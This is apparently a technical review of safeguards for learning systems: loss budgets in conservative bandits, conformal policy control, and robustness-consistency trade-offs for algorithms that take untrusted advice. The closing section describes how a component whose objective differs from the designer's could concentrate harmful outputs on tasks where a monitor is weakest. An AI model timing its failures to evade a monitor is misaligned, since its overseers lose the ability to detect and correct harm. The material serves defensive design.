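Wu and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the algorithm stays within the limit in every round and its regret is at most of the order of

√(nKL) + KL / (αμ0)

Here n is the number of rounds, K is the number of untested options, and L grows only logarithmically with n. The first term is what ordinary UCB could lose without the limit, and the second is the loss that the limit adds. Halving α doubles the second term, but running the system ten times as long hardly changes it.

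A simpler method, which the paper calls BudgetFirst, uses the baseline until the budget covers the most that UCB could lose, then lets UCB run freely. Its regret can be on the order of 1/(αμ0) times UCB's, which is 20 times with the numbers above. Conservative UCB does better because it alternates between building up the budget and using it to explore, and what it learns from early trials reduces the losses in later ones.

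No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. For any algorithm that satisfies the limit on average over n rounds, there is some set of options for which its expected regret is at least the larger of

K / ((16e + 8)αμ0) and √(Kn) / √(16e + 8)

provided n is large enough and μ0 is not too close to 0 or 1. (16e + 8 is about 51.) These two quantities match the two terms of the upper bound apart from constants and the factor L. The result applies even if the algorithm has to meet the limit only at the end. In practice, though, that freedom helps. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, an algorithm that had to satisfy only the final total performed very well, but it broke the limit in the early rounds.

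The extra regret from enforcing a loss limit also depends on how good the baseline is, because each baseline round loses only the gap between the baseline and the best option. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) measured this extra regret in simulations of 10,000 rounds in which the learner sees only which of two items a user prefers. One conservative algorithm never broke its limit, and its regret was 1.39 times that of the same algorithm without the limit. Using only the baseline produced 3.5 times the conservative algorithm's regret.

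Much of the regret added by such a limit seems to come from uncertainty about the budget rather than from the limit itself. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) simulated a version of Conservative UCB that was given its true budget. Its regret was almost the same as that of unrestricted UCB, while the ordinary version, which relied on loose lower bounds, had much higher regret. The paper's own algorithm therefore counts the rewards it has received, minus an allowance for luck, and uses a lower bound only for the next trial. If the most promising option is too risky, it looks for a safer one that is still worth exploring before it falls back on the baseline. The paper also studies limits that apply only at set times, such as every few days, which give the algorithm time to recover from a bad trial.

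### Learning from similar tasks

Zonlex shows the same page to everyone, but most systems face tasks that differ. An advertisement may suit one visitor and not the next. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes each combination of task and action by a list of features, and assumes that its expected reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown but the same for every task, so a trial with one visitor is also evidence about similar visitors.

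Their algorithm keeps the set of weights that are plausible given the data so far. It tries an action only if the total would stay within the limit even under the least favourable weights in that set. This caps the number of baseline rounds, and the cap doesn't depend on how long the system runs. In simulations with 100 actions, where the baseline was the tenth best, the algorithm used the baseline at first and then approached the performance of the unrestricted version. It never broke the limit, whereas the unrestricted version broke it in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds.

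If the baseline's expected reward isn't known exactly, the algorithm has to estimate that too. The obvious method is to compare the lowest plausible reward of the new action with the highest plausible reward of the baseline. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, points out that this can count one error twice against the allowed loss. Suppose both actions have an estimated reward of 0.5, and each estimate could be off by 0.05 because of a single uncertain weight that affects them equally. By the obvious method, the new action could be worse by 0.1, although the error cancels out and the two are equally good. Cheng estimates the difference directly, which greatly reduced the use of the baseline in experiments. The same reasoning applies to two language models that do poorly on the same tasks, so a designer would do better to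 measure the difference between them task by task than to estimate each one's average separately.

### Expected totals, actual totals and single rounds

These limits all apply to expected rewards, so a company could respect one and still run out of cash through bad luck. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) applies the limit to the actual total instead. It allows a trial only if the money already received would satisfy the limit even if the trial earned nothing. In the Zonlex example, the first trial again comes after nine baseline rounds. If it earns nothing, the company has to wait another nine rounds before the next trial. If it earns 1, the budget rises to 1, which is enough for two more trials even if both earn nothing.

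This rule is certain to stay within the limit if the baseline's reward is known and constant and no trial can earn less than zero. This holds even if an option's average reward changes over time, which could invalidate the confidence intervals in Conservative UCB. The expected loss from using the baseline also stops growing with the number of rounds. But the guarantee depends on the assumption about the worst possible trial. If a trial could earn −1, it might leave a shortfall of 1.45, and the company would need 29 baseline rounds to make it up.

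A limit on totals also allows a long bad run after a long safe record. After 10,000 baseline rounds, the budget is 500, enough for 1,111 consecutive rounds that earn nothing. Capping the budget would be a simple way to prevent this. A stricter alternative is to apply the limit to each round separately, as *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) does. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) gives the example of a recommender system that should never show a user something they would intensely dislike, however good its other recommendations are.

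When the limit applies to every round, the learner can't build up an allowance for a later trial, so it could never switch completely to an option that might earn nothing. It can only make small changes to what the baseline does. Lin and Moothedath (2026), in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, start by adding small random variations to the baseline's actions, and calculate how much variation is safe. If Zonlex treated each day as a round, it could show a new page to 10% of that day's visitors, because the other 90% would still bring in 0.45 on average. The ratio is again nine to one, but the possible loss is spread evenly over the days. This works only if the system can make partial changes, which a drone choosing between two routes can't do.

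*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) argues against percentage margins because the loss they permit grows with time. Over a million rounds, a 10% margin would let Zonlex earn 50,000 less than the 500,000 its old page would have earned. The paper's algorithm keeps the total shortfall nearly constant however long the system runs, but it requires data on what every option would have earned in every round. If the learner observes only the earnings of the option it chose, keeping the shortfall against a fixed baseline constant can make its losses relative to better options grow in proportion to time.

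Designers should therefore run the capable component in the background and score both components on every task that allows it. A weather service can score two forecasts against the actual weather whichever one it published, but Zonlex can't find out how a visitor would have responded to a page they never saw.

### When the baseline can't refill the budget

In a bandit problem, a choice doesn't affect what the options will earn later. In reinforcement learning, actions can change the state of the system, so returning to the baseline may not rebuild the budget. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that the baseline may have to start from a worse state than it would ever have reached by itself.

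Suppose the capable component lets a warehouse run out of stock. The baseline normally earns 0.5 per round, but with empty shelves it earns only 0.4 until new stock arrives. The limit still requires 0.45 per round, because it is based on what the baseline would have earned had it run the warehouse from the start. Each baseline round now lowers the budget by 0.05 instead of raising it. The rule must therefore also count each trial's effect on later rounds against the budget, because immediate rewards alone would reveal these losses too late.

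Even defining the limit is harder here. Garcelon and colleagues reject a limit on actual rewards, because even the best possible policy could break it through bad luck. They also reject an average over every way the learning process could have gone, because nobody can estimate that reliably from a single run. Instead, they compare the expected reward of the sequence of policies the algorithm used with the baseline's expected reward over the same period. Before using each new policy, the algorithm makes a pessimistic estimate of its reward and subtracts an allowance for the state in which each policy might start.

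The drawback of the extra caution is that time spent on the baseline can grow with the square root of the running time, so a system that runs four times as long might use the baseline twice as much. Garcelon and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated shop with random demand and room for up to six items. The algorithm always stayed within the limit, while the unrestricted version often broke it in the first 15,000 steps, especially when the limit was tight.

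The proof assumes that every policy will eventually get from any state to any other, so no damage is permanent. If that is false, a loss budget also needs a check that damage can be undone. The problem is much easier if each task starts afresh, because a whole task then counts as one round and the number of tasks the baseline must perform grows only logarithmically. This alone is probably reason enough to reset the system between tasks where possible.

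### Losses that a margin doesn't limit

A budget based on averages does not protect against a single irreversible loss. Zonlex's budget falls by 0.45 after a round that earns nothing, whether a visitor ignored the new page or the page leaked every customer's card details.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) notes that most learning algorithms with proven regret bounds assume that every mistake is recoverable. The paper defines each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiplies the payoffs instead of adding them. A 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round gives a high average payoff, but the chance of avoiding it for 1,000 rounds is about 37%.

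In general, any algorithm provably either keeps asking a trusted mentor for help or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn in an ordinary setting, the algorithm can ask less and less often and still do almost as well as the mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains the basic idea, which is to act alone in situations similar to those where the mentor has already helped and ask for help in unfamiliar ones. When harm is irreversible, an unfamiliar situation is a better reason for an override than having used up the allowed losses.

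Averages can also hide harm to particular people. In *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Jin and Egami (2026) imagine an intervention that helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. A rule that maximised the average outcome would give it to everyone. Their method instead limits the probability of treating a person who would have been better off without treatment. With a 5% limit, the expected number of people harmed among 1,000 is at most 50.

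Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment, so Jin and Egami replace the missing comparison with cautious substitutes calculated from randomised experiment data. They applied the method to deciding who should receive an AI-powered intervention intended to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. A company could more simply keep a separate loss budget for each group of customers, although this wouldn't protect individuals within a group.

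### Capping how far a new policy can depart from a safe one

A loss budget limits how much reward the system gives up. Sometimes the designer instead wants to limit a specific harm and has records of how often the trusted component causes it. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, use such records to decide how far an untested policy may depart from a safe one. The designer only has to choose a risk limit, the highest average harm they will accept. (The paper calls this α too, but it is not a share of the baseline's reward.)

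The method extends conformal risk control, which adjusts a setting, such as a threshold, until the average loss on a set of calibration cases is low enough. Because the loss on the next case is unknown, the average includes an imaginary case with the worst possible loss. For example, if there are 99 calibration cases, each either harmful or harmless, and the risk limit is 10%, at most 9 of them may be harmful, because the imaginary case makes it 10 out of 100. This guarantees that the expected loss on the next case is within the limit, if that case comes from the same source as the others and a safer setting never increases the loss on any case.

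A new policy breaks the first of these conditions because it chooses different actions from the policy that produced the records. But the designer knows exactly how the probabilities of the actions have changed, and can correct for the change. Suppose there are two actions. The first is harmless and the second causes an average harm of 0.3. The safe policy chooses the first 80% of the time and the second 20%, and the new policy reverses these percentages. The risk is then 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 under the safe policy and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 under the new one.

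Prinster and colleagues cap each action's probability under the new policy at β times its probability under the safe policy, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. With β at 0.5, the caps are 0.4 for the first action and 0.1 for the second. The first action's probability is below its cap and stays at 0.2, while the second's falls from 0.8 to 0.1. After rescaling, they are two thirds and one third, so the risk is 0.10.

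| Cap β | Probability of the first action | Probability of the second action | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (same as the safe policy) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 4 (same as the new policy) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.24 |

In practice, the designer doesn't know the harm of each action and has to estimate the new policy's risk from the safe policy's records, which can be done without running the new policy. Suppose that in 1,000 records the safe policy chose the second action 200 times, causing 60 harms of size 1. With β at 0.5, the new policy would choose that action five thirds as often as the safe policy does, so each of those harms counts as 1.67. The estimated risk is 60 × 1.67 / 1,000 = 0.10.

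The imaginary worst case, which also counts as 1.67, raises the estimate to about 0.1015. If the risk limit is 0.10, the cap must drop slightly, to about 0.49. Having less data requires a lower cap. With only 100 records and 6 harms, the cap would have to be about 0.41, and the true risk would be about 0.087.

The procedure starts with the smallest β and increases it until the estimated risk would exceed the limit. Simply choosing the boldest policy whose estimated risk looks acceptable would favour policies whose risk the data happened to underestimate. Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected harm under their procedure is at most

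risk limit + max(risk limit, B − risk limit) × ε

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one calibration record were different. With a risk limit of 0.1, a B of 1 and an ε of 0.02, the guarantee is 0.118. The designer therefore has to check that no single record has much influence on β.

The system can generate an output by drawing one from the new policy and accepting it with a probability that depends on how likely the safe policy is to produce it. With β at 0.5, it would always accept the first action but accept the second only one time in eight. It would reject 70% of draws and try again, so each output would take more than three draws on average. Drawing from the safe policy instead is more efficient when β is small. In this example, the system would accept 60% of those draws.

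### Three experiments

The first of Prinster and colleagues' three main experiments tests their more general version of conformal risk control, which doesn't need safer settings to reduce the loss in every case. It doesn't involve the cap on policies. The experiment used answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, gave to medical questions, which earlier researchers had split into individual claims. The system removed claims with low confidence scores, and the loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. A stricter threshold can raise this share by removing true claims. The new method kept the average share of false claims within the limit at every level tested, and it retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

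The second experiment does test the cap. A learning program chose which examples to train on from data about a robot arm, aerofoil noise and healthcare use. The researchers made some examples infeasible, and the program tended to choose these because it favoured examples with uncertain predictions. With the cap, the rate of infeasible choices stayed at the 20% target while the program's prediction errors fell. In some cases the errors fell further than without the cap, perhaps because the program wasted fewer choices.

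In the third experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of symbols in a synthetic test that imitates the design of biological molecules. Each round of training pushed the model towards higher-scoring sequences, but some were infeasible, meaning they broke the rules of the test. The share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80% without control, but with the cap the researchers could hold it near the level they chose while scores still improved.

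Moderate control performed slightly better than no control, which Prinster and colleagues again attribute to fewer wasted attempts. But the risk limit under moderate control was above 0.6, so well over half of the sequences could still be infeasible. An infeasible sequence also does no harm beyond wasting a test. The result is good evidence that a cap can help a search that is going badly, but it provides little evidence about whether a system could keep a serious harm below 1% and remain useful.

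### What the calibration assumes

The guarantee covers average risk over all tasks, so a system could meet a 10% limit by being harmless on 90% of its tasks and always harmful on the other 10%. It also averages over the calibration sets the designer might have collected, and an unlucky set could make β too high. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) addresses the second problem with a guarantee that holds with high probability instead of on average.

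The stream of tasks must also stay the same. Suppose new customers arrive for whom the second action causes a harm of 0.6 instead of 0.3. A β of 0.5 would then give a risk of 0.20, twice the limit, although neither policy has changed. Prinster and colleagues recommend monitoring for such shifts and recalibrating when they happen. But recalibration needs fresh records of harm, which arrive only after the system has served some of the new customers.

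Limiting rare harms requires many records. With a risk limit of one in 10,000 and a largest possible loss of 1, the imaginary worst case alone exceeds the limit unless there are at least 9,999 harmless records, even if the system never departs from the safe policy. If the system chose some actions five times as often as the safe policy does, the limit would require about 50,000 records. The safe policy also has the fewest records of the actions it seldom takes, which are the ones a new policy is most likely to add.

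Lastly, the designer must be able to calculate the probability of every output under both policies. This is feasible for two language models that the designer runs, since each assigns a probability to every piece of text it generates. It may be impossible if another company provides a model without sharing those probabilities. Repeating the calculation over many rounds of training is also difficult. The proof uses exact weights that take too long to compute, so Prinster and colleagues approximated them in their experiments.

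Even with exact probabilities, β limits every unusual output in the same way, whether it is dangerous or just better than anything the safe policy would produce. If a weak model would write a correct proof once in a million attempts and a strong model would write it every time, a cap of 0.5 would almost always reject the strong model's proof. The method therefore seems best suited to modified versions of the safe policy, such as the same model after further training. Using a much stronger model for tasks the weaker one can't do will require a rule that examines the output itself.

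## Limiting the worst case when the capable component may be arbitrarily wrong

A loss budget requires some knowledge of the capable component, such as a confidence interval for its rewards or the most that one trial could lose. A designer without such knowledge can still limit how badly the whole system would do if the component's output were as wrong as possible. The method comes from the study of online algorithms, which have to make decisions before all their input has arrived. It treats the capable component's output as advice that might be worthless and pairs it with a trusted algorithm whose worst case is known.

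### Two ratios instead of a failure probability

The usual measure of an online algorithm is its *competitive ratio*. This is the algorithm's cost divided by the lowest cost possible with knowledge of the future, in the situation where that ratio is highest. An algorithm with a ratio of 2 never incurs more than twice the minimum cost.

Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, use two ratios to evaluate an algorithm that takes advice. Its *consistency* is the ratio when the advice is exactly right, and its *robustness* is the ratio when the advice is as wrong as possible. Lower is better for both.

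Neither ratio depends on how often the component is wrong, so the designer doesn't need to estimate the probability of harm, which a suspicion threshold would require. A rule with a consistency of 1.5 and a robustness of 3 meets both guarantees whether the component fails once a century or every day. *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice* (Angelopoulos, Dürr and colleagues, 2019) allows a malicious source to choose the wrong advice, so robustness also covers a component that fails on purpose, provided it can affect the system only through its advice.

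### Renting or buying skis

Suppose renting skis costs 1 a day and buying them costs 100, and the skier doesn't know how many days they will ski. A skier who knew would rent for a season of under 100 days and buy on the first day of a longer one, so the lowest possible cost is the number of days or 100, whichever is smaller. A skier with no forecast can rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. This costs at most 199, or 1.99 times the minimum, and no other fixed purchase day has a lower worst-case ratio.

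Suppose the skier has a forecast. If it is right, a skier who follows it blindly pays the minimum. But if it predicts a short season and the skier goes on renting for 1,000 days, they pay 1,000 instead of 100, and the ratio rises with every further day.

Kumar and colleagues limit this with a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a lower value means more trust. The skier buys on day 100 × λ if the forecast is for 100 days or more, and on day 100 / λ if it is for fewer. With λ at 0.5, these are day 50 and day 200.

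| Forecast | Actual season | Skier pays | Lowest possible cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, and right | 100 days or more | 49 + 100 = 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| Long, and wrong | ends on day 50 | 49 + 100 = 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| Short, and right | under 100 days | 1 a day | 1 a day | 1 |
| Short, and wrong | 200 days or more | 199 + 100 = 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

The skier does worst if the season ends on the day they buy. Consistency is at most 1 + λ and robustness at most 1 + 1/λ, so the bounds are 1.5 and 3 here, where λ is 0.5. The ratios in the table are slightly lower because the skier buys at the start of the day and saves that day's rental. With λ at 0.1, the bounds are 1.1 and 11. With λ at 1, the skier ignores the forecast and both bounds are 2.

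Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii (2020), in *Algorithms with Predictions*, suggest a low λ for someone confident in the forecasts and a higher one for someone averse to risk. Choosing λ therefore usually requires an estimate of how likely the forecast is to be right, even though the guarantees themselves need no probabilities. When the forecast is for a long season, a λ of 0.5 saves 50 if the forecast is right and costs 99 more if the season ends on day 50, compared with ignoring the forecast. Against that particular error, the saving is worth the risk only if the forecast is right more than about two thirds of the time.

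### Why a cleverer rule would not help

In this problem, better consistency has to mean worse robustness. Suppose a rule costs at most 1.49 times the minimum whenever the advice is right, and it receives correct advice for a season of 150 days, in which the minimum is 100. The skier must buy by day 50, because renting throughout or buying later would cost at least 150. Now suppose the advice is the same but the season ends on the day the skier buys. If that is day 50, the skier has paid 149 when the minimum was 50, a ratio of 2.98. If it is earlier, the ratio is higher.

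Angelopoulos and colleagues give this proof for every purchase price and every level of consistency. It holds however detailed the advice is, because the skier cannot tell false advice from true before buying. They call a pair of ratios Pareto-optimal if no rule can improve one without worsening the other. For ski rental, they reach every such pair using a single bit of advice on whether the season will be shorter than 100 days. If the advice is yes, the skier buys on day 100, and if it is no, on day k. This rule has a consistency of 1 + (k − 1)/100 and a robustness of 1 + 99/k. With k at 25, the pair is 1.24 and 4.96.

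The proof covers only deterministic rules. Kumar and colleagues also have a version that picks the purchase day at random. With λ at 0.5, its consistency is about 1.27 and its robustness about 2.61, both better than the deterministic version's. Wei and Zhang proved in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) that neither version's trade-off can be improved when the purchase price is high. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Vertex Cover* (2026) extends the trade-off to the problem of choosing points in a network so that every link touches a chosen point.

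The lottery's ratios are averages over the draw, so a designer worried about single bad outcomes has reason to be careful with it. When the forecast is a long season, the lottery has about a 1.5% chance of picking day 1. If the season ended that day, the skier would have paid 100 times the minimum.

### Errors that are neither zero nor extreme

Consistency and robustness are also worst cases over every forecast the skier might receive, so they can hide easy improvements for particular forecasts. Li, Christianson and Li (2025), in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, point out that a skier with a short forecast can buy on day 100 instead of day 200. This still costs nothing extra if the forecast is right, and it lowers the worst ratio from 2.99 to 1.99. For a forecast of 120 days, buying on day 121 gives a ratio of 1.2 if the forecast is right and 2.2 at worst, compared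 with 1.49 and 2.98 for buying on day 50. For each forecast, their method finds a pair of ratios in which neither can be improved without worsening the other.

If the forecast is for 95 days and the season lasts 110, a skier who waits until day 200 to buy pays 110, while one who buys on day 100 pays 199. Waiting costs less in any season of 100 to 198 days, and 100 more in any season of 200 days or longer. The better choice therefore depends on whether small forecast errors are more common than large ones, which neither ratio measures.

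Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi (2025), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, warn that Pareto-optimal rules can be brittle, meaning that a tiny error in the advice makes them much worse. They keep the robustness requirement but use other measures to choose among the rules that meet it. One measures the gap between a rule's cost ratio and the best achievable under the same requirement, across the whole range of errors. Another takes the average cost over the worst few per cent of outcomes, which requires a probability distribution for the forecast. According to *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), a rule that responds smoothly to small errors has to give up some consistency or robustness in some problems.

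### Switching on accumulated cost

The skier makes one irreversible purchase, but many systems make a long series of decisions and can change course. The general method for these systems is to calculate the total loss that the advice and the robust algorithm would each have incurred so far, follow the advice until its total passes a limit, and then switch to the robust algorithm.

Antoniadis, Coester and colleagues (2020), in *Online metric algorithms with untrusted predictions*, apply this to systems that move between states and pay both for moving and for doing each task in the state they are in. Their rule costs at most

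9 × min(robust algorithm's ratio, 1 + 4η / OFF)

times as much as a good solution found with hindsight. OFF is that solution's cost, and η is the total distance between the states it uses and the states the advice recommends.

The 9 comes from doubling the limit at each switch. The system follows the advice until its total cost would pass 1, then the robust algorithm until its total would pass 2, then the advice until 4, and so on. A stage with a limit of 8 costs at most 8 to catch up with the algorithm and follow it, and at most 8 to return to the start, or 16 in all. When the stage with a limit of 16 begins, the system's total cost is therefore at most 2 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = 30. The algorithm taking over has already used up a limit of 4, and the other a limit of 8, so the earlier stages have cost less than 8 times the cheaper algorithm's total. Following that algorithm adds its own cost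 once more, which brings the factor to 9. Switching at random can reduce the factor to nearly 1 on average, but adds a fixed cost that grows as the factor approaches 1.

A factor of 9 is a large penalty when the capable component is usually right. In *Smoothed Online Optimization with Unreliable Predictions*, Rutten, Christianson and colleagues (2022) bring the factor much closer to 1 without random choices. In each round of their problem, an operator chooses a setting, such as how many servers to run. Each setting has a cost, and changing the setting adds another. The advice is a recommended setting, while the robust algorithm picks the setting with the lowest cost for the current round.

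The Adaptive Online Switching rule starts by following the advice. It switches to the robust algorithm only if one round there, including the moves there and back, would keep the total cost below 1 + δ times the cost of staying with the advice. Suppose δ is 0.5, each move costs 4, and the round costs 1 under either algorithm. If the advice has cost 9 so far, switching would bring the total to 9 + 4 + 1 + 4 = 18. The limit is 1.5 × (9 + 1) = 15, so the system stays with the advice. If the advice has cost 19 so far, switching would bring the total to 28, which is below the limit of 30, so the system switches.

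The robust algorithm then keeps control as long as its cost is at most (1 + δ) times the advice's cost over the same rounds, plus an allowance and an adjustment for the cost of moving back. The allowance is γ times the advice's cost since the system last started following it.

With perfect advice, the system's cost is at most 1 + δ + γ times the minimum, a factor called its consistency. The guarantee for bad advice, called the robustness bound, depends on s, the least that a round's cost increases per unit of distance from the best setting. If s, δ and γ are all 0.5, the consistency is 2 and the main term of the robustness bound is about 1,000, whereas the robust algorithm alone never exceeds 4 times the minimum cost. The true worst case may be far below 1,000, but Rutten and colleagues prove that the worst case of any deterministic rule grows exponentially as its consistency approaches 1.

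Below a certain steepness, the protection disappears. When s is 0.2, no deterministic rule with a consistency below 1.5 has finite robustness, because the advice can drift away from the robust algorithm's setting so fast that the system can never move back without breaking its guarantee for good advice. A designer who sets δ very low to please users could therefore remove the worst-case guarantee without noticing.

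The accumulated totals are essential. Under mild assumptions, a rule that considers only the current setting, the current costs and the latest advice can't combine finite robustness with a consistency below roughly 1/√(8s), which is about 3.5 when s is 0.01. This limit doesn't apply if the setting is a single number and the costs are convex, so that a compromise between two settings never costs more than the worse of them. The system can then choose a setting between the two recommendations, and a consistency of 2 requires a robustness of only 6.

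### One switch, with no return

Switching algorithms doesn't undo commitments already made. *A Switching Framework for Online Interval Scheduling with Predictions* (Antoniadis, Shahheidar and colleagues, 2025) studies a machine that must accept or reject each job as it arrives, with the aim of filling as many hours as possible. The machine can't run two jobs at once or abandon one, so accepting a job can block a better one that arrives a minute later.

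Their Trust-and-Switch rule follows the advice on every job. As each job arrives, it also calculates the best schedule that was possible with the jobs known so far. If this is better than the advised schedule, the advice can't have been perfect, and the machine changes permanently to a standard algorithm once it is free. Perfect advice never triggers the switch, so the consistency is 1. However bad the advice is,

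best possible hours ≤ θ × hours achieved + 2k

where θ is the standard algorithm's competitive ratio and k is the length of the longest job. One k covers what the advice may have lost before the switch, and the other covers a long job that overlaps it.

Suppose every job lasts either 1 hour or 5, and the standard algorithm accepts any job that fits, which gives a θ of 5. With only two job lengths, one k is enough. If 500 hours were possible, the standard algorithm alone would guarantee 100 and Trust-and-Switch would guarantee (500 − 5) / 5 = 99, so the option of using excellent advice lowers the worst-case guarantee by one hour. Antoniadis and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule with a consistency below 1.8 could guarantee more in this example, even with a forecast of every job.

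However, the rule tolerates no error. Advice that would have filled 499 hours can trigger the permanent switch, after which only 99 hours are guaranteed. A designer might prefer to let the advice fall a few per cent behind before switching, though that would need a new proof. The paper's remedy is to mix the two algorithms at random. If the machine accepts a job with probability one half whenever they disagree, the guarantee falls gradually as the advice gets worse, but it starts at only a quarter of the best possible hours.

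Another variant, SemiTrust-and-Switch, accepts any job longer than τ that fits, whatever the advice. Its consistency is 1 + k/τ, and its guarantee against bad advice is

best possible hours ≤ max(θ, Δ + 1) × hours achieved + τ

where Δ is the longest job's length divided by the shortest's. With τ at 2.5 hours in the same example, perfect advice guarantees only a third of the best possible hours, and bad advice guarantees about 83 hours out of 500. This beats Trust-and-Switch's guarantee against bad advice only if fewer than 17.5 hours were possible in total, so it seems suited to very short schedules.

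### How much protection costs

How much one guarantee must weaken to improve the other varies widely between problems. For bin packing, which means fitting items into as few containers as possible, the 2019 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues gives a rule with ratios of 1.5 for trusted advice and 6 for untrusted advice. Raising the first ratio to 1.55 lowers the second to 5.1, so a slightly weaker guarantee when the advice is right allows a considerably stronger one when it is wrong.

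*Prophet Inequality with Conservative Prediction* (Brüstle, Cohen and Leonardi, 2026) describes a much less favourable case. A seller receives offers one at a time, knows how likely each possible value is, and must accept or refuse each offer immediately. Here the ratios are fractions of what a seller who knew every offer in advance would earn on average, so higher is better. Without advice, the seller can guarantee a ratio of one half. If the advice can be wrong in any way, consistency and robustness can't add up to more than 1.

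To see why, suppose the first offer is 1, and the second is 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. A seller who knew the future would earn 1.99 on average. One who always takes the first offer earns 1, about half of that, whatever the advice. One who follows the advice earns the full 1.99 if it is always right. If it is always wrong, this seller takes 1 whenever 100 is coming and otherwise waits for nothing, earning 0.01 on average. Any change that raises the seller's earnings in one case lowers them by the same amount in the other, so tossing a coin to decide whether to follow the advice or ignore it is as good as any rule. It gives a consistency of 0.75 and a robustness of 0.25.

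The result changes if the advice is a prediction that never exceeds the highest offer. The seller can then refuse any offer below the prediction or below a minimum calculated in advance. This rule keeps the full guarantee of one half when the prediction is useless and reaches three quarters when it is perfect, which is the best any rule that keeps the one half can do. If the prediction can be too high, but the designer knows by how much at most, scaling it down still gives a slightly weaker guarantee. A designer should therefore check whether they can establish a limit on the component's errors, even in only one direction, before looking for a cleverer switching rule.

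### When a ratio is the wrong measure

A ratio doesn't show the size of the loss. In the ski table, the two wrong forecasts have almost the same ratio, but one costs the skier 99 more than necessary and the other 199. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) measures the extra cost directly, but the trade-off remains. If b is the purchase price, keeping the extra cost to order √b when the prediction is right means risking an extra cost of at least order b log b when it is wrong.

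More seriously, a robustness ratio limits only the total cost, as a loss budget does, so it treats a catastrophe as a large but finite cost. If a factory's lowest possible running cost is £10 million a year, a robustness of 3 allows another £20 million of losses, whether they come from thousands of late deliveries or one explosion.

A designer could give the explosion an infinite cost, so that any rule that might allow it has no finite robustness. The 2020 framework of Antoniadis and colleagues permits infinite costs, but only because the system sees each state's cost for the coming round before choosing a state. If the harm becomes visible only afterwards, a rule based on accumulated cost will react after the catastrophe. A recoverability check should therefore come first, so that the ratio covers only ordinary costs.

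The robust algorithm also needs a proven ratio of its own, and for some problems none exists. In the online knapsack problem, items of different values arrive one at a time, and the packer must accept or reject each immediately. Daneshvaramoli, Karisani and colleagues (2024), in *Competitive Algorithms for Online Knapsack with Succinct Predictions*, note that no algorithm has a finite ratio for the basic version. A packer who fills the bag may then see a far more valuable item, while one who waits may end up with nothing. If items are small and the packer knows the lowest and highest possible value per unit of weight, L and U, the best ratio is 1 + ln(U/L), or about 5.6 when U is 100 times L. But if those limits are wrong, the robust algorithm's guarantee no longer holds.

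Finally, the system must be able to switch to the fallback without too large a penalty. The guarantees for systems that move between states assume that the penalty for going directly from one state to another is never larger than the total penalty for going through a third. Rutten and colleagues show that if the penalty instead grows with the square of the distance, no rule can be robust and still benefit meaningfully from good advice.

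## Designing for a component that chooses when to fail

A worst-case bound also covers a component that fails on purpose. A suspicion threshold is less reliable against such a component because the designer calculates it from past error rates, which may change if the component's failures depend on how the designer checks it.

A component can choose when to fail, in this sense, without malice or awareness. Its effective objective only has to differ from the designer's (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026, *Friend or Foe*). In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) say that a model has an incentive to do something if its training makes that behaviour more likely. Training that corrects only the failures a monitor catches could therefore produce a model that fails mainly where the monitor is weak.

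The cost-based threshold is calculated as if the base rate of harm depended only on the component and its work. If the component chooses when to fail, the base rate also depends on the rule. Suppose a designer sees no harm on one kind of task for a year and, following the formula, raises the threshold there. Harmful outputs on those tasks are now more likely to get through, so the component may produce them more often.

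### Judging a monitor by its weakest group

Suppose a monitor detects 85% of harmful outputs on 90% of tasks and 35% on the other 10%. Its average detection rate is 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35% = 80%. If ten harmful outputs are spread evenly over the tasks, the monitor misses an average of two. If all ten are on the tasks where it detects only 35%, it misses an average of 6.5.

If a component puts all its harmful outputs in the group where the monitor's miss rate is highest, the monitor misses them at that rate. Lowering the miss rate in any other group doesn't help. The designer should therefore accept more needless overrides in the group with the highest miss rate and fewer elsewhere, until the miss rates are equal. If harm is ten times worse in one group, the miss rate there should be a tenth of the rate elsewhere.

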